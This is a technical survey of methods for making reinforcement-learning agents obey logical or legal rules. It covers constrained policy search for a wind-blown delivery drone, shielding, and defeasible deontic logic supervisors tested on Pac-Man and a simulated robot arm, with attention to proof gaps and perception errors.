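Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this a new kind of constrained MDP problem. Makarova and Abbas also distinguish it from the usual kind, because its constraint is logical rather than numeric. That doesn't fully explain the difference, since a designer can turn this formula into a number. If the drone incurs a cost of 1 the first time it enters the playground and nothing afterwards, its expected total cost equals its probability of ever entering. The problem falls outside the textbook form because this total is undiscounted.

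The missing discount also rules out the linear program that solves ordinary constrained MDPs. That program needs only one occupancy measure for each policy. Here each policy needs two, a discounted measure for its utility and an undiscounted one for its crossing probability. Both must come from the same policy, and that condition is not linear. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, solve a closely related problem, with the rule written in LTL. They connect two occupancy measures to a single policy through a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. This produces an optimal policy, but large programs of this kind can take very long to solve. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead improve a policy in small steps, with methods they describe as heuristics.

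### Two gradients

A stochastic policy for the windy grid is a table of 64 numbers, the probabilities of four moves in each of 16 squares. The utility V and the probability f of staying out of the playground both depend on this table. The gradient of f lists how fast f changes as each of the 64 entries increases. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this the probability gradient, and they call the corresponding list for V the utility gradient.

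Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, developed the method that computes the probability gradient. They designed it to show an engineer who is unsure of some transition probabilities which of them affect the result most. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead apply it to the drone's own action probabilities. The method works by solving a system of linear equations. It can also find only the k largest slopes, and Badings and colleagues applied it to models with more than a million states.

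The gradients conflict for the two-route drone from the first section. If it flies direct with probability q, it avoids the playground with probability f = 0.95 − 0.35q and has utility V = 5 + 3q. The slope of f is −0.35 and the slope of V is 3, so any change to q that helps the mission makes the children less safe. The rule holds when q is at most 0.43.

### Searching along a line

The simplest search starts from the safest policy, which avoids the playground with probability 0.998, and moves in 100 equal steps towards the policy with the highest utility. At step 30, for example, each entry in the table is 70 per cent of the safest policy's entry plus 30 per cent of the highest-utility policy's.

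The probability of avoiding the playground falls at every step and drops below 0.75 at about step 50. The utility falls at first and begins to rise only at around step 40. The best policy that satisfies the rule is therefore at step 0, so the search returns the safest policy unchanged. A designer who moved along the line only while the utility increased would also stay at step 0.

The dip probably arises because a blended policy chooses at random between the safe and fast policies again in every square. If the safe policy goes right and the fast policy goes up, the drone wanders and loses 1 point for each extra move.

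Tossing one coin before take-off to choose the policy would avoid this. The safe policy has a utility of about 110 and the fast one 142. A drone that used the safe policy on three trips in four and the fast one on the rest would have a utility of about 118 and would avoid the playground with probability about 0.75. But it would fly over the children on almost every trip that used the fast policy. The drone would also have to remember the result of the toss, which a table with one row per square cannot store.

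### Averaging and alternating

A second approach moves along the average of the two gradients. Abbas and colleagues report that this raised the probability of avoiding the playground to almost 1.0, which is more than the rule requires, while utility fell from its maximum of 142 to just below 110. They also note that the method does not guarantee that the probability will reach the threshold.

With averaging, as with a fixed penalty, whether the drone obeys depends on the units of utility, because moving along the average amounts to climbing V + f. In the two-route example, the average slope is (3 − 0.35)/2, which is positive, so the drone ends up always flying direct and breaks the rule. If the designer measured the same utility in tens, its slope would be 0.3, the average would be negative, and the drone would always take the detour.

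This makes the result on the windy grid puzzling. V + f fell from about 142 to below 111 during the search, even though small steps along a function's gradient increase the function. The steps may have been too large, since the learning rate was 1.0, or the program may have rescaled the gradients before averaging them.

The method that worked best alternates between the two gradients. The search follows the probability gradient when the probability is below the threshold and the utility gradient otherwise. On the windy grid, the probability rose to 0.75 and utility settled at almost 120, nearly 10 per cent more than with the other two methods. Alternating also takes less computation than averaging because each step needs only one gradient. It resembles the adjustable penalty of Lagrangian relaxation, except that the weight on the rule switches fully on or off instead of changing gradually.

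Abbas and colleagues measured about 0.3 seconds per gradient and needed roughly 300 updates, or about 90 seconds in total. They suggest that a drone could therefore revise its policy while in service when its obligations change, but say that assessing this properly needs more experiments. The grid has only 16 squares in which the drone makes a choice, and a drone already in the air would need something safe to do during those 90 seconds.

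### A policy that hovers around the limit

Under alternation, the probability q oscillates around 0.75, and any single policy along the way can be on either side of it. In the two-route example, with a learning rate of 0.01, each step along the utility gradient raises q by 0.03, and each step along the probability gradient lowers it by only 0.0035, so one step over the limit takes eight or nine steps to undo. About nine out of ten of the policies that the search passes through therefore break the rule, though only slightly, since the crossing probability is at most about 0.21 against a limit of 0.2.

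A search that returns its last policy will often return one that breaks the rule. To avoid this, the designer can keep the best policy that passed the check during the search, or aim for 0.77 when the rule requires 0.75.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also varied the learning rate and the number of slopes used in each update. When they used only the largest slope, the search never left the fast policy, and the drone avoided the playground with probability 0.01. When they used 16 or more of the 64 slopes, the final probability was between 0.75 and 0.82, and the utility was between 107 and 119. They find this encouraging because a large model might need only a fraction of its slopes. Most of the final probabilities are printed as 0.75, which could be rounded up from a slightly lower value such as 0.748.

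A separate check on the finished policy determines whether it meets the obligation, and that check has to handle randomised policies. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) provides one by combining the MDP, a trained stochastic policy and a PCTL formula into a model that Storm can verify. The method works with any learning algorithm, provided the next state depends only on the current state and action.

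### A rule with a condition

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also try a more complicated rule, under which the drone may fly over the playground if it visits the checkpoint, where somebody inspects its cargo. They rewrite this as a requirement that the drone either avoid the playground or visit the checkpoint, compute a policy for each option, and keep the one with the higher utility. Avoiding the playground with probability 0.75 gives a utility of almost 120, and visiting the checkpoint with probability 0.9 gives less than 40, so they keep the policy of avoiding the playground.

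The second figure is so low because the policy has no memory. It assigns the same moves to a square before and after the inspection, so the drone cannot switch to the short northern route once it has visited the checkpoint. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that if it could, visiting the checkpoint would be the better alternative. Adding a yes-or-no fact to the state, "cargo inspected", would allow this but double the number of states. Without that fact, the search gives the wrong answer about whether the drone should visit the checkpoint.

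The formula also treats the two events separately. A drone that visits the checkpoint on nine trips out of ten and flies over the playground uninspected on the tenth satisfies the second alternative. To require the inspection first, the designer could write ¬playground U checkpoint, which means the drone stays out of the playground until it reaches the checkpoint.

### Learning behind a shield

In the experiments so far, the search had access to the rewards. To test the method without that access, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 random grids of 12 by 12 squares. Each had 10 blocked squares, 10 pits that deducted 10 points and ended the run, 10 coins worth 5 points each, and a goal worth 10 points that also ended the run. The agent began with a random policy and an arbitrary estimate of the reward in each square, explored for 100 steps in each run, and updated its estimates afterwards.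 The rule was to avoid all the coins with probability above 0.75. This rule has no moral content. They chose it because it conflicts with the reward.

The agent learned the rewards but not the model, because it needed to know the transition probabilities and the location of the coins in advance to compute the probability gradient. During exploration, a shield also blocked any action that would have broken the rule.

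Over 500 rounds of training with alternating gradients, the average probability of satisfying the rule rose and then levelled off. The paper's text gives the threshold as 0.75 and describes the agent as approaching it, while the graph's caption gives it as 0.70 and describes the curve as levelling out below it. Either way, the average stayed below the threshold, so a typical trained policy did not quite meet the rule without the shield.

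In a second experiment, the agent left out the probability gradient and followed only its estimate of the utility gradient, while the shield kept it from breaking the rule. The agent's average reward was near zero. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas evaluated the same policy without the shield, its probability of satisfying the rule was below 0.2 on average.

This happened because the shield corrected the agent's actions but not its policy. The agent never entered the forbidden squares, so it never learned their value and kept its initial guesses. If a guess was high, each update made the agent more likely to choose moves that the shield would block. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that this happened for certain initial guesses, so it is not inevitable, but good behaviour during shielded training doesn't show that the agent would behave well without the shield.

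They conclude that an agent trained only under a shield also needs the shield in use. They suggest that an agent trained with alternating gradients could do without it, which would save computation. The first experiment supports part of this claim. Its policies were much safer than those of the second, but their average was below the threshold, so many would still breach the obligation without the shield.

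### Changing one action at a time

Makarova and Abbas give a method, with a proof, that extends policy improvement, a classical algorithm that goes through the states one by one and switches to a better action wherever it finds one. They consider only deterministic policies and formulas of the form P≥λ[Φ U Ψ], which mean that with probability at least λ, Φ holds until Ψ does. For the drone, Φ could be "not in the playground" and Ψ "at the hospital". This formula is slightly stricter than the original rule, because the drone also has to reach the hospital.

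The algorithm starts from a feasible policy, which it finds by computing the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy the formula. It then repeats these steps for each state s:

1. Compute the utility of every state under the current policy, and the probability x of satisfying the formula from every state.
2. For each action a available in s, compute Y(s,a) = Σ T(s,a,s′) · x(s′), where T(s,a,s′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′. This is the chance of success if the agent takes a once and then follows the current policy.
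3. Discard every action for which Y(s,a) is below λ. If no policy can satisfy the formula from s, keep all the actions.
4. Among the remaining actions, find the one with the highest utility, and switch to it if it improves on the current one.

With a small probability ε, the algorithm can instead pick one of the remaining actions at random and adopt it even if it lowers the utility.

Makarova and Abbas prove that, with ε = 0, the algorithm converges to a feasible policy that is a local optimum, meaning that no change to the action in a single state raises the utility without breaking the formula. They first argue that every policy along the way is feasible, because the algorithm discards actions with too low a chance of success. Each change also raises the utility of some state, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the changes must eventually stop, at which point no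 permitted change is an improvement.

They tested it on two small models and found the true optimum in each case by trying every policy:

| Model | Rule | Best possible utility | Result with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | P≥0.4[F s3] | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| Four states | P≥0.56[¬s3 U s2] | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| Six-state robot grid | P≥0.3[F s2] | 78.71 | 26.03 |
| Six-state robot grid | P≥0.85[¬hazard U goal2] | 168.42 | stopped at a local optimum |

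The first rule was easy to satisfy on the four-state model. Two changes to the initial policy raised the probability of reaching s3 from 0.44 to 1 and the utility from 69.98 to 71.05. The algorithm found this policy in four steps and needed nine to confirm that nothing else would help.

On the robot grid, the algorithm found a policy with only a third of the best possible utility. The initial policy had a utility of 14.64 and differed from an optimal one only in state s4, where it went east instead of west. But the algorithm reached s1 first and made a change there that raised the utility to 26.03. After that, reaching the optimum required changing both s1 and s4, and neither change alone counted as an improvement. The result can therefore depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the states.

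Random exploration helps to a degree. Makarova and Abbas ran the algorithm 100 times for each of several values of ε. For the harder rule on the robot grid, the best setting, ε = 0.4, reached the global optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. Too little exploration left the search stuck, and too much kept the policy from settling. Given unlimited time, a search with ε above 0 will visit the best policy, but Makarova and Abbas concede that this is little more than brute force. Trying every policy is easy with six states, but the cart-pole model, with 50,000 states and 15 actions, would have 15^50,000 policies.

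Makarova and Abbas justify considering only deterministic policies by noting that there is often an optimal policy that is deterministic. When a constraint is binding, there may be none, as with the two-route drone.

### A gap in the guarantee

The proof that every policy stays feasible has a gap. The algorithm compares the chance of success from state s with λ, but the rule applies to the chance of success from the start. If the drone has already risked failure on the way to s, any further risk may bring its chance of success from the start below λ.

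A small example, which is not in the paper, shows the problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.85. The start state has one action, which leads to state s with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end. In s, a safe action always reaches the goal, while an action with a higher reward reaches it with probability 0.85 and otherwise fails.

The search begins with the safe action, so the trip succeeds with probability 0.9 and the rule holds. When the algorithm examines s, the other action has Y = 0.85. This is not below the threshold, so the action stays on the list, and the algorithm switches to it because it has a higher reward. The trip now succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which breaks the rule.

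The algorithm does not recover from this. The next time it checks the start state, the only available action has Y = 0.765 and fails the test, leaving no action to choose. In s, the higher-reward action still passes. The paper's appendices explain how to find states with a success probability of 0 or 1, how to translate an MDP into stit logic, and how the experiments were run, but they do not solve this problem.

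A related problem arises if the drone can hover. Suppose that in s it can either fly on and reach the goal for certain, or hover for a higher reward. Under the current policy it flies on, so x(s) = 1. Hovering leads back to s, so Y is also 1 and hovering passes the test. But once the algorithm adopts it, the drone never leaves s, and its chance of reaching the goal is 0. The calculation of Y assumes that the drone hovers only once and then follows the old policy, but under the new policy it hovers every time it is in s.

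The test can also be too strict. The drone might reach a certain square on one trip in a hundred, and even the best action there might succeed only half the time. That square barely affects the chance of success from the start, but none of its actions has a Y of 0.85, so the algorithm has none to choose from there either.

Testing the whole changed policy would fix the algorithm. Before accepting a switch, the algorithm would compute the probability of success from the start under the new policy, and reject the switch if this probability is below λ. Every accepted policy would then be feasible, and the rest of the proof would hold. However, the algorithm would have to solve one system of linear equations for every action it considers, where the published version only computes a weighted sum. For the cart-pole model, this could mean solving up to 750,000 systems in a single pass over the states.

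The gap does not undermine the experimental results, because Makarova and Abbas list checking the final policy against the formula among their evaluation criteria. It does matter for the larger project, described by Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues in *No Bad Surprises*, whose expected result is a process for designing an agent "guaranteed to meet explicitly given norms". With the published algorithm, that guarantee has to come from model checking the finished policy.

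## A rule prover that filters actions: a Pac-Man agent and a robot arm

The methods tried on the drone change its policy until the policy meets the rule. A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and check each action just before the agent takes it. This is useful when the policy is a large neural network that is hard to repair, or when the rules change often. The guarantee then depends on the component that decides which actions to block.

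### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build that component from a safety specification, a temporal formula requiring that some bad event never happens. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The agent learns to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand.

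The shield comes from solving a game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment picks the next observation, within limits the designer has set, and the system picks an action. An algorithm finds every position from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that lead to such positions. In the tank, it stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres in that time, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100. Doing so breaks no rule at first, but two seconds later the system may have no legal action left.

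Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind the shield never breaks the specification, and that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the guarantee for agents that use neural networks, which the shield can treat as a black box. The proof assumes that the tank behaves as the model allows. The model can be coarse, with ranges for the flows and no probabilities, but the guarantee no longer holds if a pipe bursts and water leaves faster than 1 litre per second.

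A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. With the second kind, the designer has to decide what the agent learns from a blocked action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained an agent behind a shield, and it never learned the value of the forbidden squares. A penalty might have helped. But Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even with penalties, the final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Penalties can also reduce performance. In a grid where a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, the only version that found the best path had no penalties and let the agent submit three ranked choices at each step.

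In their other tests, a simulated car driving round a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it still crashed at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent's score stayed about the same. The agent learned from screen images, but the shield's information was always correct because it came from the simulator's internal state, a source that a robot with a camera doesn't have.

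This kind of shield cannot help the drone flying in wind. Even the most careful policy enters the playground on about two trips in a thousand, so the system does not start the game in a winning position.

Safety specifications are also poorly suited to rules that take effect only after another rule is violated. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the example of a merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them to market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and if it is in danger it must negotiate by handing over its goods. It cannot avoid one dangerous area on its route, but it can avoid a second. When Neufeld translated both rules into LTL, the merchant could never leave the area around its home. Dropping the ban and keeping only the duty to negotiate made the best route run through both dangerous areas. Neither result matches the purpose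 of the rules, which is for the merchant to enter danger only when it must.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic, in which people write down legal and ethical rules much as they state them, handles such cases more directly. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a priority order over the rules. It has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule, a → b, means that b holds whenever a does.
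- A defeasible rule, a ⇒ b, means that b follows from a unless something overrides it.
- A defeater, a ⇝ b, never establishes b. It only blocks the opposite conclusion.

A subscript O marks a rule about what ought to be the case, and a subscript C marks a rule about what counts as what. The rules "at a red light, do not turn right" and "turning right at a red light is allowed if the road is clear" become:

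- red_light ⇒_O ¬turn_right
- red_light, road_clear ⇝_O turn_right

Given only the fact red_light, a theorem prover derives that the driver ought not to turn right. Adding the fact road_clear makes the defeater apply, so the prover no longer derives the prohibition. It does not derive a duty to turn right either, so the driver may turn or not. Exceptions are awkward to express in classical logic because a new fact never removes a conclusion.

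When one rule requires an action and another forbids it, the higher-priority rule prevails. If the two rules are unranked, the prover derives neither conclusion, so a designer who forgets to rank them can accidentally cancel both duties.

The logic also has a compensation operator, written ⊗, which is unrelated to the ⊗ that means "ought" in the drone logic. The formula ⇒_O a ⊗ b means that the agent ought to bring about a, and if it fails, it ought to bring about b. The rule about the holiday cottage becomes ⇒_O ¬fence ⊗ white_fence, and building a fence causes no contradiction.

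In defeasible deontic logic, every obligation comes from a rule that somebody wrote, so a person who objects to an obligation can find the rule that produced it. The reward has no influence on obligations, unlike in the drone logic, where obligations come from utility and a bad reward produces a bad obligation.

### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, place a prover for this logic in the control loop of an agent that has already learned its task. They call the added module a normative supervisor. When Neufeld and colleagues introduced it in 2021, they said they chose this logic because it is fast, easily accommodates changes to the rules, and produces proofs that show how the prover reached each conclusion.

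At every step, the supervisor does the following:

1. It translates the current state into facts, such as the position of each object.
2. It combines these with the rules into a theory, adding that taking one action counts as not taking any other.
3. It runs the prover and removes the actions that break a rule.
4. If no action remains, it selects those that break the rules least.

The agent then takes the best of the actions it receives:

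π_N(s) ∈ argmax Q(s,a), over the actions a in A_N(s)

Q(s,a) is the utility the agent has learned to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and A_N(s) is the set of actions the supervisor allows. The supervisor needs only the facts about the current state and some rules about how the world works, not transition probabilities or a model of what might happen next.

Neufeld describes two ways to do the third step. The faster version runs the prover once per state and removes each action it proves is forbidden. The slower version checks each action separately, testing whether taking it would leave an obligation unmet. It needs more computation but covers more rules. For example, if a rule obliges the merchant to negotiate and several actions count as negotiating, no single one of them is obligatory, so the faster version cannot handle the rule correctly.

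With the slower version, the merchant behaved as intended. It crossed the dangerous area it could not avoid, handed over its goods when attacked, and took the safe route round the second. This is a single path in a game without chance events, but the LTL translation could not produce this behaviour.

The fourth step selects an action when every option breaks a rule. Neufeld proves that, in the slower version, the chosen action violates no more obligations than any alternative available at that moment. But counting violations gives every obligation the same weight. Suppose a car must either hit a cyclist, which breaks one rule, or swerve across a solid line while leaving too small a gap, which breaks two. Counting violations therefore favours hitting the cyclist. Neufeld handles such conflicts by adding rules that reinforce the more important one, so that breaking it counts more than once.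 The car's designer would have to notice the problem beforehand and include three copies of the rule about cyclists. Other supervisors weigh the arguments of different stakeholders instead of counting violations.

The supervisor falls back on the least-bad option only when no action is permitted, and doing nothing is often permitted. In the Singapore example, waiting behind the illegally parked car breaks neither rule, so unless another rule forbids blocking the road, the supervisor would keep the agent's car there until the other driver returned.

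### Pac-Man under a rule

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating food pellets while ghosts try to catch it. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared", and while they are scared the player can eat them for extra points. Neufeld imposed the rule "do not eat ghosts", which he calls the vegan norm.

The prover cannot apply this rule directly, because the agent can only move in four directions or stop. Further rules have to define which moves count as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if a scared ghost is close enough to enter the same cell. Because Pac-Man cannot know where a ghost will move next, Neufeld chose a cautious reading, under which a move breaks the rule if it could reasonably end in eating a ghost.

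Neufeld tested the supervisor on three policies in a maze with two ghosts, running each for 1,000 games. One policy moved at random. He labelled the two trained policies "safe" and "hungry", and the hungry one had been able to earn up to 800 points a game from ghosts.

| Policy, with supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | −449 | 0.003 |
| Safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
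| Hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |

The safe policy won about as often and scored about as much as it had without the supervisor. The hungry policy lost the points it had earned from eating ghosts but still won nine games in ten. Neufeld compares these results with those of an agent that other researchers had trained not to eat ghosts. Over 100 games, that agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,268.5 on average. The random policy ate no ghosts in almost every game but never won, which shows that the filter does not make an agent skilled at the game.

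The remaining violations came from states where no action was permitted, rather than from prover errors. The supervisor logs these states, and Neufeld used the logs to reconstruct what had happened. In nearly every case, Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts, so every available action counted as eating one. The exception was a corner position that occurred once in 2,000 games. Neufeld also proves that these are the only two situations where the vegan rule permits no action.

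The theory for each state rarely had more than 50 rules, and the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. Finding the least-bad action took 45.6 milliseconds on average. This is fast enough for a game, but the theories for a car under a full traffic code would be much larger.

A second version of the rules derives the same behaviour from a more abstract duty. Pac-Man ought to be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. The prover again forbids eating ghosts. Most people would accept the first two statements, and the moral question is whether a ghost is a person. The assumption that it is takes up a single line, which anyone can find, dispute and delete. A penalty for eating ghosts would produce the same behaviour without recording the reason for it.

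### What a step-by-step filter cannot foresee

The supervisor judges each action when the agent is about to take it, so it cannot steer the agent away from trouble several steps ahead. Neufeld's example is a self-driving car whose shortest route leads through private land. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary, and the car has to turn round, although it could have chosen a legal route at the start.

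The same weakness can let a legal choice lead to a later violation. In the hot-water tank, a filter that looked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 95 litres, because the level could rise to 97 at most. But after two seconds the level could reach 99, and one rule would then require the valve to stay open while the other required it to close. A shield avoids this by working out the consequences beforehand, but it needs a model of the environment.

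A smaller version of Pac-Man, with a grid of five by three cells, one ghost and one power pellet, shows how much a late filter can reduce an agent's performance. The player gains 500 points for winning and loses 500 for being caught. Without the supervisor, an ordinary learning agent won 68.5 per cent of its games, scored 442 on average and ate 0.85 ghosts per game. With the supervisor, it ate none, but it won only 46.6 per cent of its games and its average score fell to 25. Neufeld attributes this to the small maze, which has few safe places. The policy probably contributed too, since it was learned in a game where catching the ghost was a good plan, and the supervisor interrupted that plan at its last step.

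### Training with the prover's verdicts

Neufeld's answer is to use the prover during training as well. Neufeld, in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), gives the agent a second reward next to the one for the game:

R_N(s,a) = p if the prover derives that a is forbidden in state s, and 0 otherwise

Here p is a negative number. The prover identifies the bad situations from the rules, so the designer does not have to list them by hand. A policy is "ethical" if it does as well as possible on this second reward from every state, and "ethical-optimal" if it earns the most game reward among the ethical policies.

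The deontic reward that Makarova and Abbas assume for the drone plays the same role, but they never write it down. In Neufeld's method, the prover computes the reward from rules that are already given, which avoids the circularity that worried Makarova and Abbas.

Neufeld proves that the size of p does not affect which policies are ethical. Replacing −1 with −100 multiplies every policy's value on the second reward by 100, so their ranking stays the same. This is compatible with the two-route drone result, where no penalty reliably produced the best policy with a crossing probability of at most 0.2, because the goals differ. An ethical policy in Neufeld's sense has the fewest expected violations, with later ones discounted. For the drone, that policy is the detour, and any penalty above 8.57 selects it. This goal is simpler, but an agent pursuing it gives up any amount of mission reward to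 remove a small risk.

Neufeld tried two ways of combining the rewards. One adds them, with a weight w on the second reward. If an ethical policy exists, there is always a w that gives an ethical-optimal policy, but the designer has to find it, and with a fixed w the size of p matters again. The other method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, needs no weight. In each state it keeps the actions with the best value on the second reward and chooses among them by the first reward.

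He trained the agents for 9,000 games of the small Pac-Man, under the benevolence rules, and tested them on 1,000. Both methods learned the same policy:

| Training | Supervisor in use | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Game reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Both rewards | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both rewards | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

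Training with the prover's verdicts reduced the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth, but the agent still ate about 142 in 1,000 games. Nearly all of these were avoidable, since the same agent ate only one with the supervisor switched on. After 9,000 games the agent had evidently not reached the ethical policy in the definition. The theorem about penalties concerns the optimal policy, so designers cannot use it to tell how close a trained agent has come to that policy.

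The combination gave the best results in every column, except that Pac-Man ate one ghost by accident when they collided just as it reached the power pellet. The combination scored slightly more than the unconstrained agent, even though that agent could earn points from ghosts. An optimal unconstrained agent should score at least as high, so the one in the first row had probably not finished learning either.

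Training an agent on the rules is less flexible than using the supervisor. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer has to retrain the policy from scratch whenever the norms change. If the supervisor is also used, a new rule takes effect at once, but the agent will not anticipate it until it has retrained.

The second reward also works poorly for duties that apply when another duty is broken. Suppose the agent ought to do a and, if it does not, ought to do b, while c is a third option. Because the agent can take only one action at a time, the duty to do a forbids both b and c. Both earn the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer b. Neufeld suggests penalties that grow with the number of violated rules. Restraining bolts, a later method, can handle such duties, according to the research news site AIhub.

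### A robot arm under a legal code

In Pac-Man, the supervisor got the ghosts' positions from the game. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to a simulated robot that has to work out the facts from camera images. A robot arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide, to the cell opposite its starting point. The centre cell is off-limits.

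The arm plans its pushes with a learned world model instead of learning by reinforcement. The model is a neural network that predicts a compressed description of the situation after a push. Small additional networks, called probes, estimate the cube's position and the colour of a sign from this description. A planner builds a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long, carries out the first push of the best one, and then plans again.

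The full legal code has twelve rules, and these do most of the work:

- The cube must not be in the centre cell.
- A yellow sign obliges the robot to push the cube to a yellow check-in cell first.
- When the cube gets there, the sign turns green, or red if the cube has already passed through the centre.
- A green sign permits the centre cell, and this permission outranks the ban.
- If the cube is in the centre cell illegally, the robot must push it out. In the logic this is cube ⇒_O ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4), where cell 4 is the centre.

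The rules are designed to conflict when the sign is red, which stops the robot. One law then obliges the cube to be in the centre, while the ban obliges it to stay out. The logic treats both as permitted, and another law forbids movement whenever both are permitted.

Waldner and colleagues compared agents that use the same planner but treat predicted violations differently. The "realistic" agent ignores the law. The "social" agent removes illegal pushes from its tree of plans. The "deviant" agent keeps them but adds a cost for each violation, a form of the fixed penalty in the earlier examples, so it breaks the law when doing so brings the cube more than 6.7 centimetres closer to its goal per violation. Each agent ran 50 variations of each of eight tasks, for a total of 400 runs. A run counted as legal if no part of the cube ever entered an illegal cell.

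The social agent stayed legal in 64.7 per cent of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent (about 11 per cent). But it got the cube to its goal in only 66.2 per cent of runs, compared with 99.8 per cent for the realistic agent and 95.8 per cent for the deviant agent. Its success rate was lower mostly because accidental violations turned the sign red and froze the agent.

The sign did change the social agent's behaviour. When the cube was outside the centre, the agent pushed it in on 7.4 per cent of its decisions if the centre was forbidden, and on 53.5 per cent if a green sign permitted the centre.

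Waldner and colleagues also changed the law during a run. At the third step they turned the sign white and added a law requiring the cube to return to its start. In 152 of the 400 runs the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of these it had entered with a green sign, so the amendment turned a lawful position into a violation. Because of the duty to leave the centre, the cube was out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. The experiment shows that compensatory duties are useful when rules change, since without one the code would have required nothing of a robot already in breach.

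The legal reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each push. The program also logs every verdict with the law and facts behind it, so an auditor can trace a violation to a wrong fact or a wrong rule.

### Errors in the facts

The legal agent breaks the law in more than a third of its runs, mostly because of errors in perception. Waldner and colleagues call the difference between the real situation and the facts given to the prover the grounding isomorphism gap. ("Isomorphism" is the term in legal computing for a close match between a legal text and its formal encoding.) To measure the gap, they ran the social agent with the simulator's true positions in place of the probes' estimates. It then stayed legal in 93 per cent of runs, about 28 percentage points more than with the estimates.

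The predicted position of the cube was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average. A cube centred in a cell has only about 2.2 centimetres to spare on each side, so an average error is enough to put part of it over the cell's edge. One prediction in ten was wrong by at least 6.7 centimetres, half the width of a cell, and one in a hundred by at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell.

The errors also give the robot duties it should not have. The law that requires it to push the cube out of the centre applied 129 times to the social agent, and in 68 of these cases the cube was not in the centre. The robot therefore wasted effort making amends for violations it had not committed, and the percentage of legal runs does not measure this waste. A home robot with the same fault might keep apologising for things it had not done, or call an ambulance for somebody who was well.

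When the planner added a 4-centimetre safety margin on every side of the cube, the share of legal runs rose from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent. The margin also got more cubes to their goals, because a violation froze the robot. In most such systems, extra caution reduces performance. The margin covers the average error but not the rare large ones, for which Waldner and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into error bounds. They leave the best margin size for future work.

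The logic is correct throughout, in the sense that each verdict follows from the rules and the facts supplied, but those facts can be wrong, as with the drone's outdated playground map. Unlike in the drone example, Waldner and colleagues quantify the problem. They did so in a simulation where they also locked the cube's rotation, and they expect a physical robot to show further errors.

### Several readings of one law

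"The cube must not be in the centre cell" looks precise, but an engineer has to decide what "in" means before a planner can use it. The rule could concern the middle point of the cube or its whole footprint. It could also apply along the entire path or only where the cube comes to rest between pushes. Waldner and colleagues call this the ontological isomorphism gap, because one legal conclusion has several faithful translations into constraints. They scored the same runs under four readings, for the ban on the centre cell alone:

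| Reading of the ban | Realistic agent | Social agent | Deviant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube, entire path | 11.3% | 65.5% | 44.8% |
| Middle point, entire path | 13.8% | 94.8% | 55.7% |
| Whole cube, at rest | 13.0% | 83.3% | 49.7% |
| Middle point, at rest | 35.2% | 97.8% | 68.0% |

Waldner and colleagues adopted the strictest reading. Depending on the reading, the social agent's compliance rate ranges from 65.5 to 97.8 per cent for the same robot behaviour. The social agent is 5.8 times as likely to comply as the realistic agent under the strictest reading, 6.9 times as likely if only the middle point counts along the path, and 2.8 times as likely if only the middle point at rest counts. A manufacturer that could choose the reading after the test could report almost perfect compliance.

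These figures come from rescoring, so they do not show how the robot would behave if its planner enforced a looser reading. It would probably take the shorter path across the edge of the centre cell, which would then be legal, and its compliance under the strict reading would fall.

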